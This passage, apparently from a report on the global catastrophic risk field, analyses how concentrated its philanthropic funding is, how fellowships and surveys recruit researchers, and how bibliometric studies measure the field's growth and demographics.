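Such donors may profit from the companies that their grantees study or want to regulate. To address this, Coefficient and Good Ventures donate their equity in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation by default. The Astralis Foundation, a newer funder in Britain and Sweden that expects to move about $100 million in 2026, refuses money from major AI companies and their employees. Coefficient's rule can't remove the financial interests of other donors to the field who made their fortunes in AI.

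### Where the money goes

AI receives most of what the largest specialist funders give. In 2025, Coefficient's AI fund listed 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and its general fund for catastrophic risks listed 43 worth $85 million. The AI fund made up 79% of their combined total. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 organisations that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended by cause, and found that 86% of the money went to AI and 7% to biosecurity.

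Coefficient Giving also has a biosecurity fund. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, the fund has made more than 140 grants since before Covid-19, worth over $260 million in total, which is less than the AI fund gave in 2025 alone. AI has also changed the case for this work. When Coefficient invited biosecurity proposals in 2026, it argued that AI could make it easier for people to develop new biological weapons.

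Private funding for nuclear work has been harder to raise. The MacArthur Foundation, long one of the field's largest funders, announced in 2021 that it would leave. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, has tried to fill some of the gap. In 2025 it helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive nuclear philanthropy. That sum is useful to a small field, but Coefficient's AI fund gave as much every eleven days, on average, in 2025. Longview itself entered 2026 with four grantmakers for nuclear work and six for AI.

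General work on catastrophic risk is the hardest category to measure, because a grant under that heading may support a student conference, a report on food supplies or an AI group.

### How concentrated the funding is

Manifund has the best recent figures on how concentrated funding is, but they cover only AI safety. Many are estimates, and those for 2026 include planned funding.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
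|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1,000 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15 million | $40 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $8 million |
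| Long-Term Future Fund and its successor | $1 million | $4 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None | $45 million |
| BlueDot Impact | None | $11 million |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | $10 million |
| Total | $566 million | $1,852 million |
| Coefficient's share | 72% | 54% |

The 72% figure could be too high because it includes Coefficient's entire general fund for catastrophic risks, some of which supports work on other subjects. Without that fund, the share falls to 67%. Astralis raised and spent more than $30 million in its first 18 months. If it gave that much in 2025 alone, the share falls further, to 63%.

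The estimate of Coefficient's share could also be too low, because Coefficient does not publish every grant. The $160 million for Resolution, for example, does not appear in its public database. A 2025 comment on Jacco's post suggested that the database might be missing up to half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. Coefficient has since added many grants, but if half the spending were still missing, its share would be about 84%. A reasonable summary is that its share is roughly two-thirds to four-fifths.

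The apparent drop to 54% in 2026 is uncertain because it relies on $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published its AI grants by November. Without that money, Coefficient's share is 62%. Estimates for the other funders can also change a lot within months. An August edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* doubled Longview's apparent giving in the first half of 2026 to project $350 million for the year. The November edition gives $200 million, a target from hiring materials that Longview has since taken down.

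The funders are also less independent of one another than their number suggests. Moskovitz is paying $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 main round and is one of the backers of Lightcone Commons, a new scheme in which invited evaluators recommend grants. BlueDot Impact, which gives small grants to people entering the field, received $25.6 million from Coefficient. Some money therefore appears in the table twice, once when Coefficient pays a funder and again when that funder pays a researcher.

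Some people have roles at more than one fund. The head of the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund is also an evaluator for Lightcone Commons, and the founder of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sits on an advisory board at Schmidt Sciences. An applicant who fails to convince one of them may be assessed by the same person at another fund.

No comparable total exists for catastrophic risk as a whole. Such a total would have to include money from foundations that work on nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate, and from governments and universities. The *EA Grants Database*, a website launched in 2026, covers more causes than Manifund does, but it gathers what effective altruist funders publish, so it has the same gaps as their records. None of these sources includes what AI companies spend on their own safety research. Coefficient's share of all money spent on reducing catastrophic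 risks must be far below 72%. For independent AI safety groups, the figure that matters most is probably Coefficient's share of the money they can apply for.

### Speed and freedom, at a price

In 2015, researchers without support from a few large donors mostly had no funding, because research councils were wary of the subject and hardly any other foundations were interested. Open Philanthropy could support people before their work looked respectable, and it often let them choose their own questions.

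Large donors can also act quickly. In early 2025, Coefficient's technical AI safety staff decided that the field lacked money and people more than ideas. They published a list of research they wanted to fund and changed how they approved grants. That year they made more than 200 grants and more than tripled their spending. A research council would have found it hard to move that fast, and so would a dozen foundations that first had to agree with one another.

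Several well-known groups outside AI have shrunk while funding for AI risk has grown. One reader of Jacco's data pointed out that ALLFED had to downsize massively, and that the Cambridge centre and Baum's institute also shrank. Jacco had found that Open Philanthropy's spending on the other catastrophic risks stayed about level. Both can be right if more of the money outside AI went to biosecurity and less to general research, but the data can't show whether this happened because they leave out the Survival and Flourishing Fund and several other funders.

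A second donor may not help these groups if it has the same priorities as the first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund spent an even larger share on AI than Coefficient's two funds did, so if one refused a specialist in famine after nuclear war, the specialist had little reason to expect better from the other. Skoll, Szombatfalvy and the MacArthur Foundation offered more variety because they disagreed about which threats deserved money. Skoll has closed his fund, and MacArthur has left nuclear work.

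Critics argue that dependence on a few funders shapes what researchers are willing to say. Researchers have an obvious incentive to hold back criticism when one organisation supplies most of the available money, but the effect is hard to establish because anyone who softens a paper to protect a grant is unlikely to admit it.

Funders sometimes act on what grantees say in public. In October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a recommended grant to one researcher because of public statements that it found objectionable and contrary to its values. Its organisers had already said that they did not want to fund people who advocate violence, or work that would foreseeably inflame public debate about AI. Most donors would refuse money to people who promote violence, but the second rule leaves far more to the funder's judgement. The episode shows that applicants can lose an already announced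 grant because of a public statement, though it is not evidence that the fund punishes criticism of itself.

In his 2025 letter, Berger warned of a related danger, the "strategic funder" who believes he has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. As a safeguard, he recommends supporting any project that is good enough for its cost, even if it doesn't fit the funder's plan. That would protect researchers with unfashionable ideas better than a plan drawn up in advance, but Coefficient's staff would still decide which projects were good enough.

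## Drawing people in and training them

The Future of Humanity Institute had many applicants when it advertised jobs, but Sandberg recalls that the staff often found them too narrowly focused and too little interested in linking their work to other people's. No university yet offered a degree in the subject. People came to it through internet forums, effective altruism, or a profession that already dealt with one of the dangers, and each background left gaps. From 2018, with more money available, organisers in several countries set up programmes to fill those gaps.

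### Mailing lists and blogs

In the 1990s Bostrom, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson all wrote on the Extropians mailing list, where Bostrom later announced his 2002 paper. A list like that mostly reached people who already called themselves transhumanists. In November 2006 the Oxford institute helped start Overcoming Bias, a public group blog about rationality and the future. Yudkowsky posted there almost daily for about two years on probability, common errors of reasoning and artificial intelligence. His posts became the founding texts of LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

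Many readers came because they wanted to think more clearly, and then encountered the arguments about AI. Yudkowsky's novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which he published online in instalments from 2010, brought in others who had been looking for fan fiction.

### Effective altruism

Giving What We Can asked members to donate part of their income. 80,000 Hours, which began in Oxford in 2011 and is named after the number of hours in a typical career, advised people on how to spend their working lives. Student groups ran talks and reading groups, and the movement's conferences, EA Global and the smaller EAGx events, introduced students to potential employers.

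The process was often slow, as several career histories in Asya's *The case for AI safety capacity building work* show. A student named Marius received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning, began AI safety research on a small grant in 2022, and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Ryan read LessWrong and the Harry Potter novel at school but did not expect advanced AI soon. He encountered the idea again through effective altruism around 2020, during a physics doctorate in Queensland, and moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then to AI. He now helps to run MATS, the training programme that began as a student project.

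Asya works on the Coefficient Giving team that funds this kind of recruitment, and she chose people whose work she rates highly. The histories show how someone can go from reading a book to getting a job, but not how many others read the same book and did something else.

### The established professions

Specialists in nuclear policy or epidemiology can work on global catastrophes for decades without meeting either of these communities. Some joined the field by teaching in it. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, a historian of climate science, taught a Stanford course on preventing human extinction. In 2023, Rose Gottemoeller, a former deputy secretary general of NATO, spoke to research fellows in Cambridge about negotiation.

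Younger people brought ideas from their own disciplines. Ximena, one of the alumni profiled in 2023 by ERA, the Existential Risk Alliance in Cambridge, had studied geography and disaster risk. Ximena found that existential risk researchers concentrate on the hazard, while disaster researchers pay more attention to who is vulnerable to it. Sarah Weiler, who studied international relations, spent a summer comparing ways to reduce nuclear risk. She then took her training outside the field, becoming a data scientist at the European Commission's research centre, where she worked on early warning of conflict.

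Organisers had to look for recruits in different places. In March 2023, Futerman advertised the Cambridge programme on a geoengineering mailing list in a post titled *Existential Risk Alliance Summer Research Fellowship*, noting that earlier fellows had studied ways of reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

### What people said had brought them in

Between September and November 2020, Open Philanthropy surveyed people who did, or might do, work that it considered important for the long-term future. Eli Rose ran the survey with Claire Zabel, who led the funder's grants in this area. Rose says they asked well-connected advisers to suggest people with unusually promising careers. One test was whether the adviser would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite organisation to keep the person from being shut out of the field. Rose and Zabel invited 242 people, and 217 answered the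 questionnaire, which took about three hours, and received $200 each.

After people responded, a group of advisers gave each respondent a confidential weight to reflect the expected value of their career. A person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with weights of 50. Rose admits that this felt "weird and risky to do", and says the advisers were very uncertain about the numbers.

In the questionnaire, respondents rated how much 34 organisations, writings, groups and forums had increased the good they expected to do. Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that organisations received 60–70% of the credit, writings 20–30%, and groups and forums 10–20%. 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and student groups, the Oxford institute, and the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Peter Singer all did well on several measures. On a separate question about their few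 largest influences, respondents gave about 30% of the credit to conversations with particular individuals. Rose and Zabel had thought it plausible that a few efforts would have more than 100 times the effect of the rest, but the differences were much smaller.

Respondents to Open Philanthropy's survey first encountered these ideas at a median age of 20, and 27% had heard of them by 18. The most common introduction was through a friend, partner or relative, though no single person had introduced more than two respondents. The advisers typically noticed newcomers two to four years after this first contact. The median year of first contact was 2015, so the survey mostly describes how people entered the field in the mid-2010s.

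Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, which had about ten times as many respondents as Open Philanthropy's survey, also asked where people had first heard of effective altruism. Personal contact was again the most common answer. About 7% named a podcast, against 2% in Open Philanthropy's survey, largely because the broadcaster Sam Harris had interviewed William MacAskill that year. Open Philanthropy's respondents named a class at school or university more often, 4% against 2%. A reader calculated plausible ranges of 2.1% to 7.7% for the first figure and 1.3% to 2.5% for the second, so this difference may be due to chance.

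Open Philanthropy repeated its survey in 2023 with 329 people. This time Asya reports the answers to an open-ended question about the four most important influences on each person's career.

| Influence | Share who listed it | People |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 25% | 82 |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% | 66 |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 12% | 38 |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 11% | 37 |
| MacAskill's writing | 5% | 17 |
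| Peter Singer's writing | 4% | 14 |
| Bostrom's writing | 4% | 12 |
| Toby Ord's writing | 4% | 12 |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 3% | 9 |

These percentages count people, while the 2020 figures divide up credit, so the rise from "10–20%" for groups to "25%" is not a trend.

Asya stresses that 60% of respondents named at least one programme her team was funding. This is good evidence that organised recruitment reaches people who go on to work in the field, but weaker evidence that the funder chose its grants well, because it supported so many of the available programmes that a recruit would probably have encountered at least one.

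### What the surveys leave out

Rose and Zabel wanted respondents who knew effective altruist ideas well enough not to find the questions strange, or who had a close contact in the community. Their examples of fields they asked about include AI, biosecurity and emerging technologies, but not nuclear policy or climate science. Most people from the established professions therefore had little chance of an invitation. The results can't show what share of researchers on catastrophic risk came through effective altruism.

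Rose also warns that these are mainly success stories. Two student groups that each produced five respondents would look equally good in these surveys, even if one had reached 50 students and put off five while the other had reached 500 and put off 200. There are hints of this problem even among those who stayed. Respondents more often reported bad feelings or effects from organisations and writings connected with the rationalist community, as the readers of LessWrong and its offshoots call themselves. Anyone that community drove away completely would not have been in the sample.

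Respondents may also misjudge what shaped their careers. Someone who credits a student group with their career cannot know whether they would have come across the same ideas later without it.

### Two years in Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute started the two-year Research Scholars Programme in 2018 to address its recruitment problem. Scholars learned from the institute's staff and contributed to its work. That year the institute also began to fund doctoral students elsewhere in Oxford whose research fitted its interests, in subjects including law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology. These students had their own departments and supervisors, so they had somewhere to continue their research if the institute ran into trouble.

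The first ten research scholars to leave did so in the autumn of 2020, and Future of Humanity Institute's *Next steps for departing research scholars* gives the plans of eight:

- Three took posts at the institute itself, in biotechnology, AI safety and the management of the scholars' programme.
- Two expected to stay elsewhere in Oxford, one as a doctoral student affiliated with the institute and the other as a postdoctoral fellow in the ethics of AI.
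- One joined the new Georgetown centre on emerging technology as an analyst.
- One received $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund to run a research institute on uncertainty.
- One began a master's degree in economics in London.

These are good results for a first cohort, but half of the eight still depended on the institute in some way. In August, Hadshar (2020) had announced in *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like* that applications were open for a third cohort. The hiring freeze began a few months later and removed both the training posts and the jobs that scholars were most likely to move into.

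### Summer fellowships

A summer programme costs less than a two-year post, and the newcomer and the host can quickly find out whether research is a good fit. Fellows choose a question, work on it full-time with an experienced mentor, attend talks and write up their results.

| Programme | Length | Who it was for | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge, 2023 | 8 weeks | Students and junior researchers from any country | AI, biosecurity, climate, nuclear and general questions |
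| Stanford, 2025 | 10 weeks | Stanford students | Existential risks in general |
| Chicago, 2025 | 10 weeks | Undergraduate and graduate students | AI, pathogens, nuclear weapons, and pressures such as migration and conflict |
| Pivotal Research, London, 2024 | 9 weeks | Applicants interested in emerging technology | AI and biosecurity |

Students and faculty started the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) together in May 2020. By June 2022, it had received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for all its activities, according to the wiki entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Its *SERI Summer Fellowship* promised each fellow weekly advice from a professor, a postdoctoral researcher or someone in industry. For summer 2026, the programme was part of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, and SERI had 164 active applications.

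Chicago's programme began as the Chicago School of Existential Risk, a 12-week fellowship that the local effective altruism group advertised. It later became the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory, or XLab. In 2025 the university offered fellows $7,500 with a room and meals, or $9,500 without. Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* (2025) records a grant of $244,728 to the university, one of two totalling $380,800.

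The Swiss Existential Risk Initiative ran its first fellowship in 2021, and Open Philanthropy supported the summer programme with two grants totalling $286,500. In 2024 the organisation announced its new name, Pivotal Research, and a fourth fellowship, which it held in London (Pivotal Research, 2024). The grant for that summer was about $396,000 (Good Ventures, *Pivotal Research — Summer Research Fellowship (2024)*, 2024).

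In Cambridge, students and researchers founded a similar initiative in April 2021, and its fellowship later became a separate organisation, ERA. In 2022 the initiative offered a ten-week paid fellowship and invited undergraduates to apply alongside more experienced people. By then Open Philanthropy had given the initiative nearly $750,000. Researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) mentored the fellows. CSER's *CERI Fellows 2022* (2022) describes one pair who examined how companies that make DNA to order could screen out requests for dangerous viruses.

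### Advice without a fellowship

Seth Baum's Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) has run a cheaper scheme since 2019. Anyone interested in the subject can send a short email asking for advice or a chance to collaborate. In 2023 the institute heard from 50 people and spoke to 43 of them (GCRI 2023). Its staff held 44 individual calls and three group calls, and made 54 introductions. Those who answered the public invitation lived in 15 countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, India, Vietnam and the Philippines, and about half were in the United States or Britain.

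Baum's staff turned away hardly anyone, and participants did not have to leave a job or get a visa. But a call and an introduction cannot teach someone to do research. The institute counts conversations and contacts, which measure its effort. Measuring the effect would require finding out what participants did next.

### From 556 applicants to research posts

ERA's 2023 fellowship is a useful example because ERA has published figures on both its applicants and its alumni. ERA's *Hiring Retrospective* (2023) reports 631 applications from 556 people, some of whom applied in more than one subject. Staff scored the written answers and invited 80 people to a half-hour interview. The final score weighted the application and the interview five to three. ERA had planned about 20 places but accepted 31 people, including some who would work remotely.

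Besides the 31 fellows' own projects, ERA put on 34 talks and other events with speakers in eight weeks, starting with a two-day introduction for people who might never have studied existential risk. Fellows rated their gain in knowledge 8.4 out of 10 and their gain in research skills 7.1.

ERA's *Alumni outcomes* names 27 former fellows and their employers, out of more than 200 who have passed through its programmes since 2021. It lists four at the Centre for the Governance of AI and three at the UK AI Security Institute. The list is partial and not sorted by year, so it doesn't show how many of the 2023 fellows held research posts three years later. Two of the 27, Claire Dennis and Iyngkarran Kumar, can be matched to the 2023 programme. Both are listed at the Centre for the Governance of AI, though according to ERA's longer profile of Dennis, she has since moved to Microsoft.

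| Stage | People | Share of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied in 2023 | 556 | 100% |
| Invited to interview | 80 | 14% |
| Became fellows | 31 | 6% |
| Would appear on the alumni list at ERA's average rate | About 4 | Under 1% |
| Matched to the list by name | 2 | 0.4% |

The last two rows undercount the people in research posts, because ERA chose whom to feature and listed only people working on risks from advanced AI. A 2023 fellow with a good job in nuclear policy, for example, would not be on the list. The true number is somewhere between two and 31, and ERA could probably find it by emailing its alumni if it has kept in touch with them.

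Even a complete count would not show how much the fellowship had achieved, because ERA picked people who were likely to do well anyway. The 49 people who were interviewed but did not get a place would make a useful comparison. Suppose 15 of the 31 fellows (48%) and 15 of the 49 (31%) now hold research posts. If the two groups had started out equally strong, about five or six fellows would owe their posts to the programme. But the fellows were probably stronger to begin with, since ERA chose them over the others, and the real effect would then be smaller.

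Selection takes up applicants' time. ERA asked people to spend no more than two hours on the form, but 17 fellows later reported an average of 6.8 hours. If everyone took that long, the 631 applications took about 4,300 hours in total. ERA paid for about 9,900 hours of research, assuming 31 people worked 40 hours a week for eight weeks. On these figures, applicants spent slightly more than two hours applying for every five hours of funded research. ERA concluded that it should shorten the form slightly and be honest about its length. It also wanted one person to mark everybody's answers to a given question, because some markers are more generous than others.

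### Too few posts and too few supervisors

ERA alone has trained about five times as many people as the Future of Humanity Institute employed at its peak. Some fellows are students who want a summer's experience, and others go into government or companies. But specialist institutes outside AI have shrunk and could hire only a small part of each year's fellows.

Asya thinks the field badly needs more people, especially to found and run training programmes. She argues that if you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to devote a career to the problem, you nearly double what you would have achieved alone. The gain depends on what the friend would otherwise have done. A year of recruiting adds 30 years of work if the friend stays for 30 years and would not otherwise have joined, but only two if the friend would have joined two years later anyway. It adds nothing if there is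 no post for the friend, or if the friend takes one that an equally good person would have filled.

Both views can be right, because a field can be short of experienced managers while beginners compete for a few junior jobs. One reader of Asya's post thought the risk of failure put good people off starting new programmes. They suggested that the funder promise a stipend for up to five years to anyone who tried, failed and could not find another decent job.

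Supervision is harder to expand. At ERA's 2023 introduction, four people from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk gave or shared six of the eight talks. ERA expects speakers to have less time for each programme as the number of fellowships grows. It also admits that it taught research methods rather badly, partly because projects need such different skills. It says there is a general lack of training in what good methods for studying existential risk look like.

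ERA gave each fellow a research manager as well as an outside mentor, so that the mentor did not have to provide all the day-to-day help. It also opened some sessions to people from the ILINA Program in Nairobi, a Latin American group, and the Swiss and Chicago programmes. The larger audience did not seem to make the talks worse, and many were online and very easy to share. ERA later thought it should have shared more of them.

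### A few universities and one movement

In the 2020 survey, student groups at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard received 40–55% of the credit that respondents gave to local and student groups. Rose suggested that there might be room for much more impact at universities like Princeton and MIT.

The fellowships recruited somewhat more widely. About a third of ERA's 2023 fellows came from the United States and a third from Britain, and no other country had more than two. ERA thought more variety would be valuable but was unsure how to get it. The balance between the sexes was more even, with 16 men, 13 women and two people who were non-binary or did not specify. Open Philanthropy offered grants for new university courses and for people changing careers, which could help those whose university has no student group. Visas remain an obstacle. According to *Summer Research Fellowship (2026)*,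 Chicago could accept only people already entitled to work in the United States.

Reliance on effective altruism could also put students off the whole subject if they disliked the movement or had read about the fraud at FTX. Asya counts Bankman-Fried's actions among the substantial harms of past work in this area, though she believes the benefits were much larger.

Some organisers tried to separate work on global catastrophic risk from the effective altruism movement. During the 2023 fellowship, ERA's staff told fellows that they need not take a position on effective altruism, and invited speakers who belonged to the movement, were ambivalent about it or criticised it. Open Philanthropy's *AMA* shows that by October 2023 the funder had renamed its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team "GCR Capacity Building". The department above it, formerly the Longtermism team, became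 the Global Catastrophic Risks team. The new names would put off fewer nuclear or public health specialists, but most of the staff, grantees and money still came from the effective altruism community.

### The move towards AI

The work narrowed, although the names became broader. Asya writes that the capacity-building team now concentrates mostly on AI. The team had 11 staff and gave away more than $150 million in 2025. Chicago's fellowship still covered other risks, but its 2025 grants came from a call for projects to help people deal with advanced AI.

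In 2023 ERA still listed AI, biosecurity, climate, nuclear risk and a miscellaneous category as its subjects. Climate and nuclear risk together drew 151 applications that year, about a quarter of the total, while AI drew nearly half. The Swiss programme had settled on AI and biosecurity by the time it moved to London. Chicago raised its stipend to $10,000 for 2026 and limited its fellowship to AI safety and nuclear security, so it no longer covered climate risk. Stanford still invited projects on existential risks of any kind that summer.

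## Publishing, and measuring what the field produces

Summer fellows usually finish with a piece of written research and must then decide where to publish it. No journal specialises in global catastrophic risk, so someone who has spent ten weeks on food supplies after a nuclear war lacks the list of well-known journals that a young economist could try.

This also makes the field hard to measure. You can measure how much economists publish by counting the articles in economics journals. Papers on catastrophic risk are scattered across journals of philosophy, agriculture, medicine and computer science, so anyone counting them must first decide which ones belong. Some researchers have searched for the field's own vocabulary, while others have asked volunteers to judge papers by their abstracts, and the two methods give quite different results.

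### A search for two phrases

The 2025 review by Jehn and colleagues has the fullest count of documents that use the field's terms. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work, for "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk" in titles, abstracts and, where OpenAlex had them, full texts. They found 3,437 documents.

They then compared the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite the same works. Two studies of volcanic winter will probably share many references even if one author is a geologist and the other an economist.

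Jehn and colleagues divided the strength of each link by the number of times the shared reference appears in the whole dataset, so widely cited references count for less. If 500 documents cited Bostrom's 2002 paper and four cited a report on seaweed, two papers that share the Bostrom reference would gain 1/500 of a point of similarity, while two that share the seaweed report would gain 1/4. Without this correction, papers on very different subjects would look similar just because they took a definition from Bostrom.

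Software grouped the documents into clusters according to these links. Roughly half of the documents dropped out because they shared few or no references with the main group, as did any cluster of five documents or fewer. Each author then read the titles and abstracts in the remaining clusters. They removed eight clusters that most of them thought irrelevant and three more that had very few relevant documents. This left 1,105 documents, 32% of the original search results, in ten clusters.

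| Cluster | What the documents discuss |
|---|---|
| Foundations | Definitions, types of risk, ways to estimate probabilities, duties to future people |
| Artificial intelligence | Dangers from advanced AI, doubts about them, nearer-term harms, the moral status of digital minds |
| Climate change | Routes from warming to global catastrophe, conflict, the risks of reflecting sunlight |
| Governance | International institutions and law, innovation, more on reflecting sunlight |
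| Pandemics | Covid-19 and earlier outbreaks, how the public sees risk |
| Transhumanism | Whether changing human biology or moral character would raise or lower the risks |
| Reasoning and risk | Biases in judging rare dangers, the influence of science fiction |
| Global resilience and food security | Food after a loss of sunlight or electricity, islands as refuges |
| Risk management and mitigation | Crises that spread through connected systems, lessons from past disasters |
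| Emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures | Synthetic biology and its possible misuse |

AI accounts for about a quarter of each year's publications, and climate change comes second.

The clustering is imprecise. Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, a general book on existential risk, is in the food security cluster. Most of the pandemic papers use "existential risk" to mean any grave danger, and the transhumanism cluster still contains articles unrelated to the subject.

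Jehn and colleagues found some overlap in references between all the clusters, with the strongest links running from the Foundations cluster to climate change and AI. This is some evidence that the authors belong to one field, but it is weaker than it looks because the method had already excluded documents that shared no references with the rest.

### Growth since 2010

The count rises from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. That is a fifteenfold increase in 13 years:

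annual growth = 15^(1/13) − 1 ≈ 23%

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln 1.232 ≈ 3.3 years

The growth rate is rough because the 2010 count is small and approximate. If the true count was 15, growth falls to 19% a year and the doubling time rises to nearly four years.

Science as a whole grows much more slowly. *Growth rates of modern science* (2014) estimates its growth from the number of works from each year that later papers cite. In one estimate, this number grew by 9.35% a year between about 1929 and 2002, doubling every 7.8 years. At that rate, ten documents would have become 32 after 13 years. This rate is probably too high for science as a whole, because authors cite recent work more than old work, so the real gap may be wider.

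New fields often grow fast in percentage terms because they start from almost nothing. *Growth rates of modern science* (2020), a later study with the same title, describes both growth at a constant percentage and growth along an S-shaped curve, where the rate falls as the total nears a limit. The two look much the same in the early years. Another 13 years of 23% annual growth would bring the field to about 2,250 documents in 2036, which seems unlikely because its specialist institutes outside AI are shrinking.

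The count dipped in 2020, although scientific publishing as a whole did not. Pandemics was the only cluster that grew that year, so Jehn and colleagues suggest that researchers had turned to Covid-19, some of them outside academia. This is plausible, since life scientists made a similar switch. But the yearly totals are small enough that a slow year for a few productive authors could also have contributed.

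The Foundations and Governance clusters made up a larger share of the literature up to 2010 than they do now. Since then, authors have spread more evenly across the clusters, and Governance's share has steadily declined.

### Who writes it

About 60% of publications come from the United States and Britain, and most authors are men. Jehn and colleagues put the share of men at around 75%, using software that guesses gender from first names. The software misclassifies some people and has no category for those who are neither men nor women, but it should be good enough for a rough total. Men make up about 85% of authors on food security, and only the pandemic and biotechnology clusters come close to an even balance.

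None of the ten most prolific authors is a woman. Ten names drawn at random from a group that is three-quarters male would include no women about 6% of the time, so chance is a possible but unlikely explanation. However, the ten are not independent draws, because many of them belong to the small group behind the food security papers, and each joint paper counts toward every co-author's total. A small group also dominates the Foundations cluster, where Seth Baum is the leading author.

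Jehn and colleagues attribute the gender imbalance partly to the field drawing its first members from philosophy and the technical sciences, which were already mostly male. They also mention biased professional networks and a lack of women in senior posts.

### Errors in the count

No cluster deals with nuclear war, the danger that first led scientists to organise against a global catastrophe. This is due more to vocabulary than to a lack of research. Nuclear specialists had their own terms and colleagues long before Bostrom and Cirkovic published their book, so they had little reason to adopt a new label. In the United Nations digital library, by contrast, nuclear war made up 69% of the mentions of existential hazards, according to Boyd and Wilson, whom Jehn and colleagues cite.

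The search even missed Jehn's own study on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, because the study used neither phrase. Authors who write about the details of one remedy often don't mention the general idea that led them to it. A count of phrases therefore underrepresents practical work compared with broad discussion.

The search also inflates the annual totals, which still include some irrelevant documents and others that mention catastrophic risk only in passing. Part of the growth since 2010 may come from researchers in other fields adopting the phrase "existential risk". If OpenAlex has the full text for a larger share of recent papers than older ones, the search would also have found passing mentions more easily in papers from 2023 than in those from 2010. These errors are unlikely to explain a fifteenfold rise, but they would make the estimate of 23% annual growth too high.

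Bibliographic coupling also can't place a document if OpenAlex lacks its reference list or if its author cites an unusual set of works. Many general books on existential risk and several important critiques of the field dropped out for these reasons. Jehn and colleagues searched the dropped documents by hand and discussed the relevant ones, but left them out of the ten clusters.

The people doing the sorting also had a stake in the result. Five of the nine authors of the review by Jehn and colleagues were affiliated with ALLFED or the Cambridge centre, and Open Philanthropy paid for the work. The authors recommended more research outside AI, which would help their own institutes, though the recommendation may still be right. Readers can check the sorting because the code and data are public. Bibliometrics had little agreed guidance on what such a study should report. *Guidance List for repOrting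 Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), the first guideline from an international consensus process, appeared a year after the review.

### A bibliography built by volunteers

*Accumulating evidence using crowdsourcing and machine learning* (2020) describes an earlier bibliography with a much wider search. Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues built it at the Cambridge centre and called it The Existential Risk Research Assessment, or TERRA. Luke Kemp and Lalitha Sundaram worked on both TERRA and the 2025 review.

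The team searched Scopus, a commercial catalogue, for nearly 30 terms, including "doomsday", "apocalypse" and "survival of humanity". A publication had to be explicitly about a global catastrophe, whatever label it used. For example, a study of the chance that an asteroid kills everyone would qualify, but not a study of the geological traces of a past impact.

Such a broad search returns many irrelevant publications, so the team asked volunteers to sort them. Anyone could take part, and those who assessed at least 500 publications could become co-authors. By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 of the 12,635 publications in the database. Of these, 2,313 had been judged relevant by at least one person.

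The volunteers often disagreed. For every person who called one of these publications relevant, roughly one other called it irrelevant. They agreed more about which publications to leave out, and more about biotechnology than about any other risk.

The size of the field therefore depends heavily on the rule for including publications. Of the publications that at least one person had assessed, 23% received at least one favourable vote, which would give about 2,900 across the whole database. Of those that at least two people had assessed, 11% received two favourable votes, which would give about 1,300. Six years later, Jehn and colleagues arrived at 1,105 publications, using a different catalogue and a much narrower search.

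Shackelford and his team also trained a neural network on the volunteers' decisions, using the first 200 words of each abstract. They could then set it to favour completeness or to save time. For 2,758 publications that nobody had yet assessed, they estimated these results:

| Setting | Publications left to read | Of which relevant | Share of relevant publications found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most complete | 1,258 | 305 | 96% |
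| Middle | 696 | 233 | 75% |
| Quickest | 243 | 122 | 50% |

With the most complete setting, volunteers would read fewer than half of the publications and miss about 4% of the relevant ones. The quickest setting would save far more work but miss half of the relevant ones. The project's website, CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)*, offers monthly updates from June 2019 onwards. A publication enters the main bibliography only after at least one person has assessed it.

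The TERRA data also give reason to doubt the growth figures. Jehn and colleagues say these data show the same overall trend as their own. But Shackelford and colleagues, whose analysis ended with 2017, reported a rapid rise in publications after 2000 and then a rapid fall after 2010, which surprised them. Both statements could be correct, since Jehn and colleagues may have used a later version of the data, but the two accounts still don't clearly agree about the years between 2010 and 2017. Scopus data can't resolve this because the database concentrates on journal articles and omits many of the field's books, including Martin Rees's *Our Final Century*.

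### Journals, books and forums

*Futures* and *AI & Society* publish more of the field's papers than most other journals, but neither covers the whole field. *Futures* is about the future in general, and many of its articles are behind a paywall. The field's papers in *AI & Society* fall mainly in the clusters on AI and on reasoning about risk.

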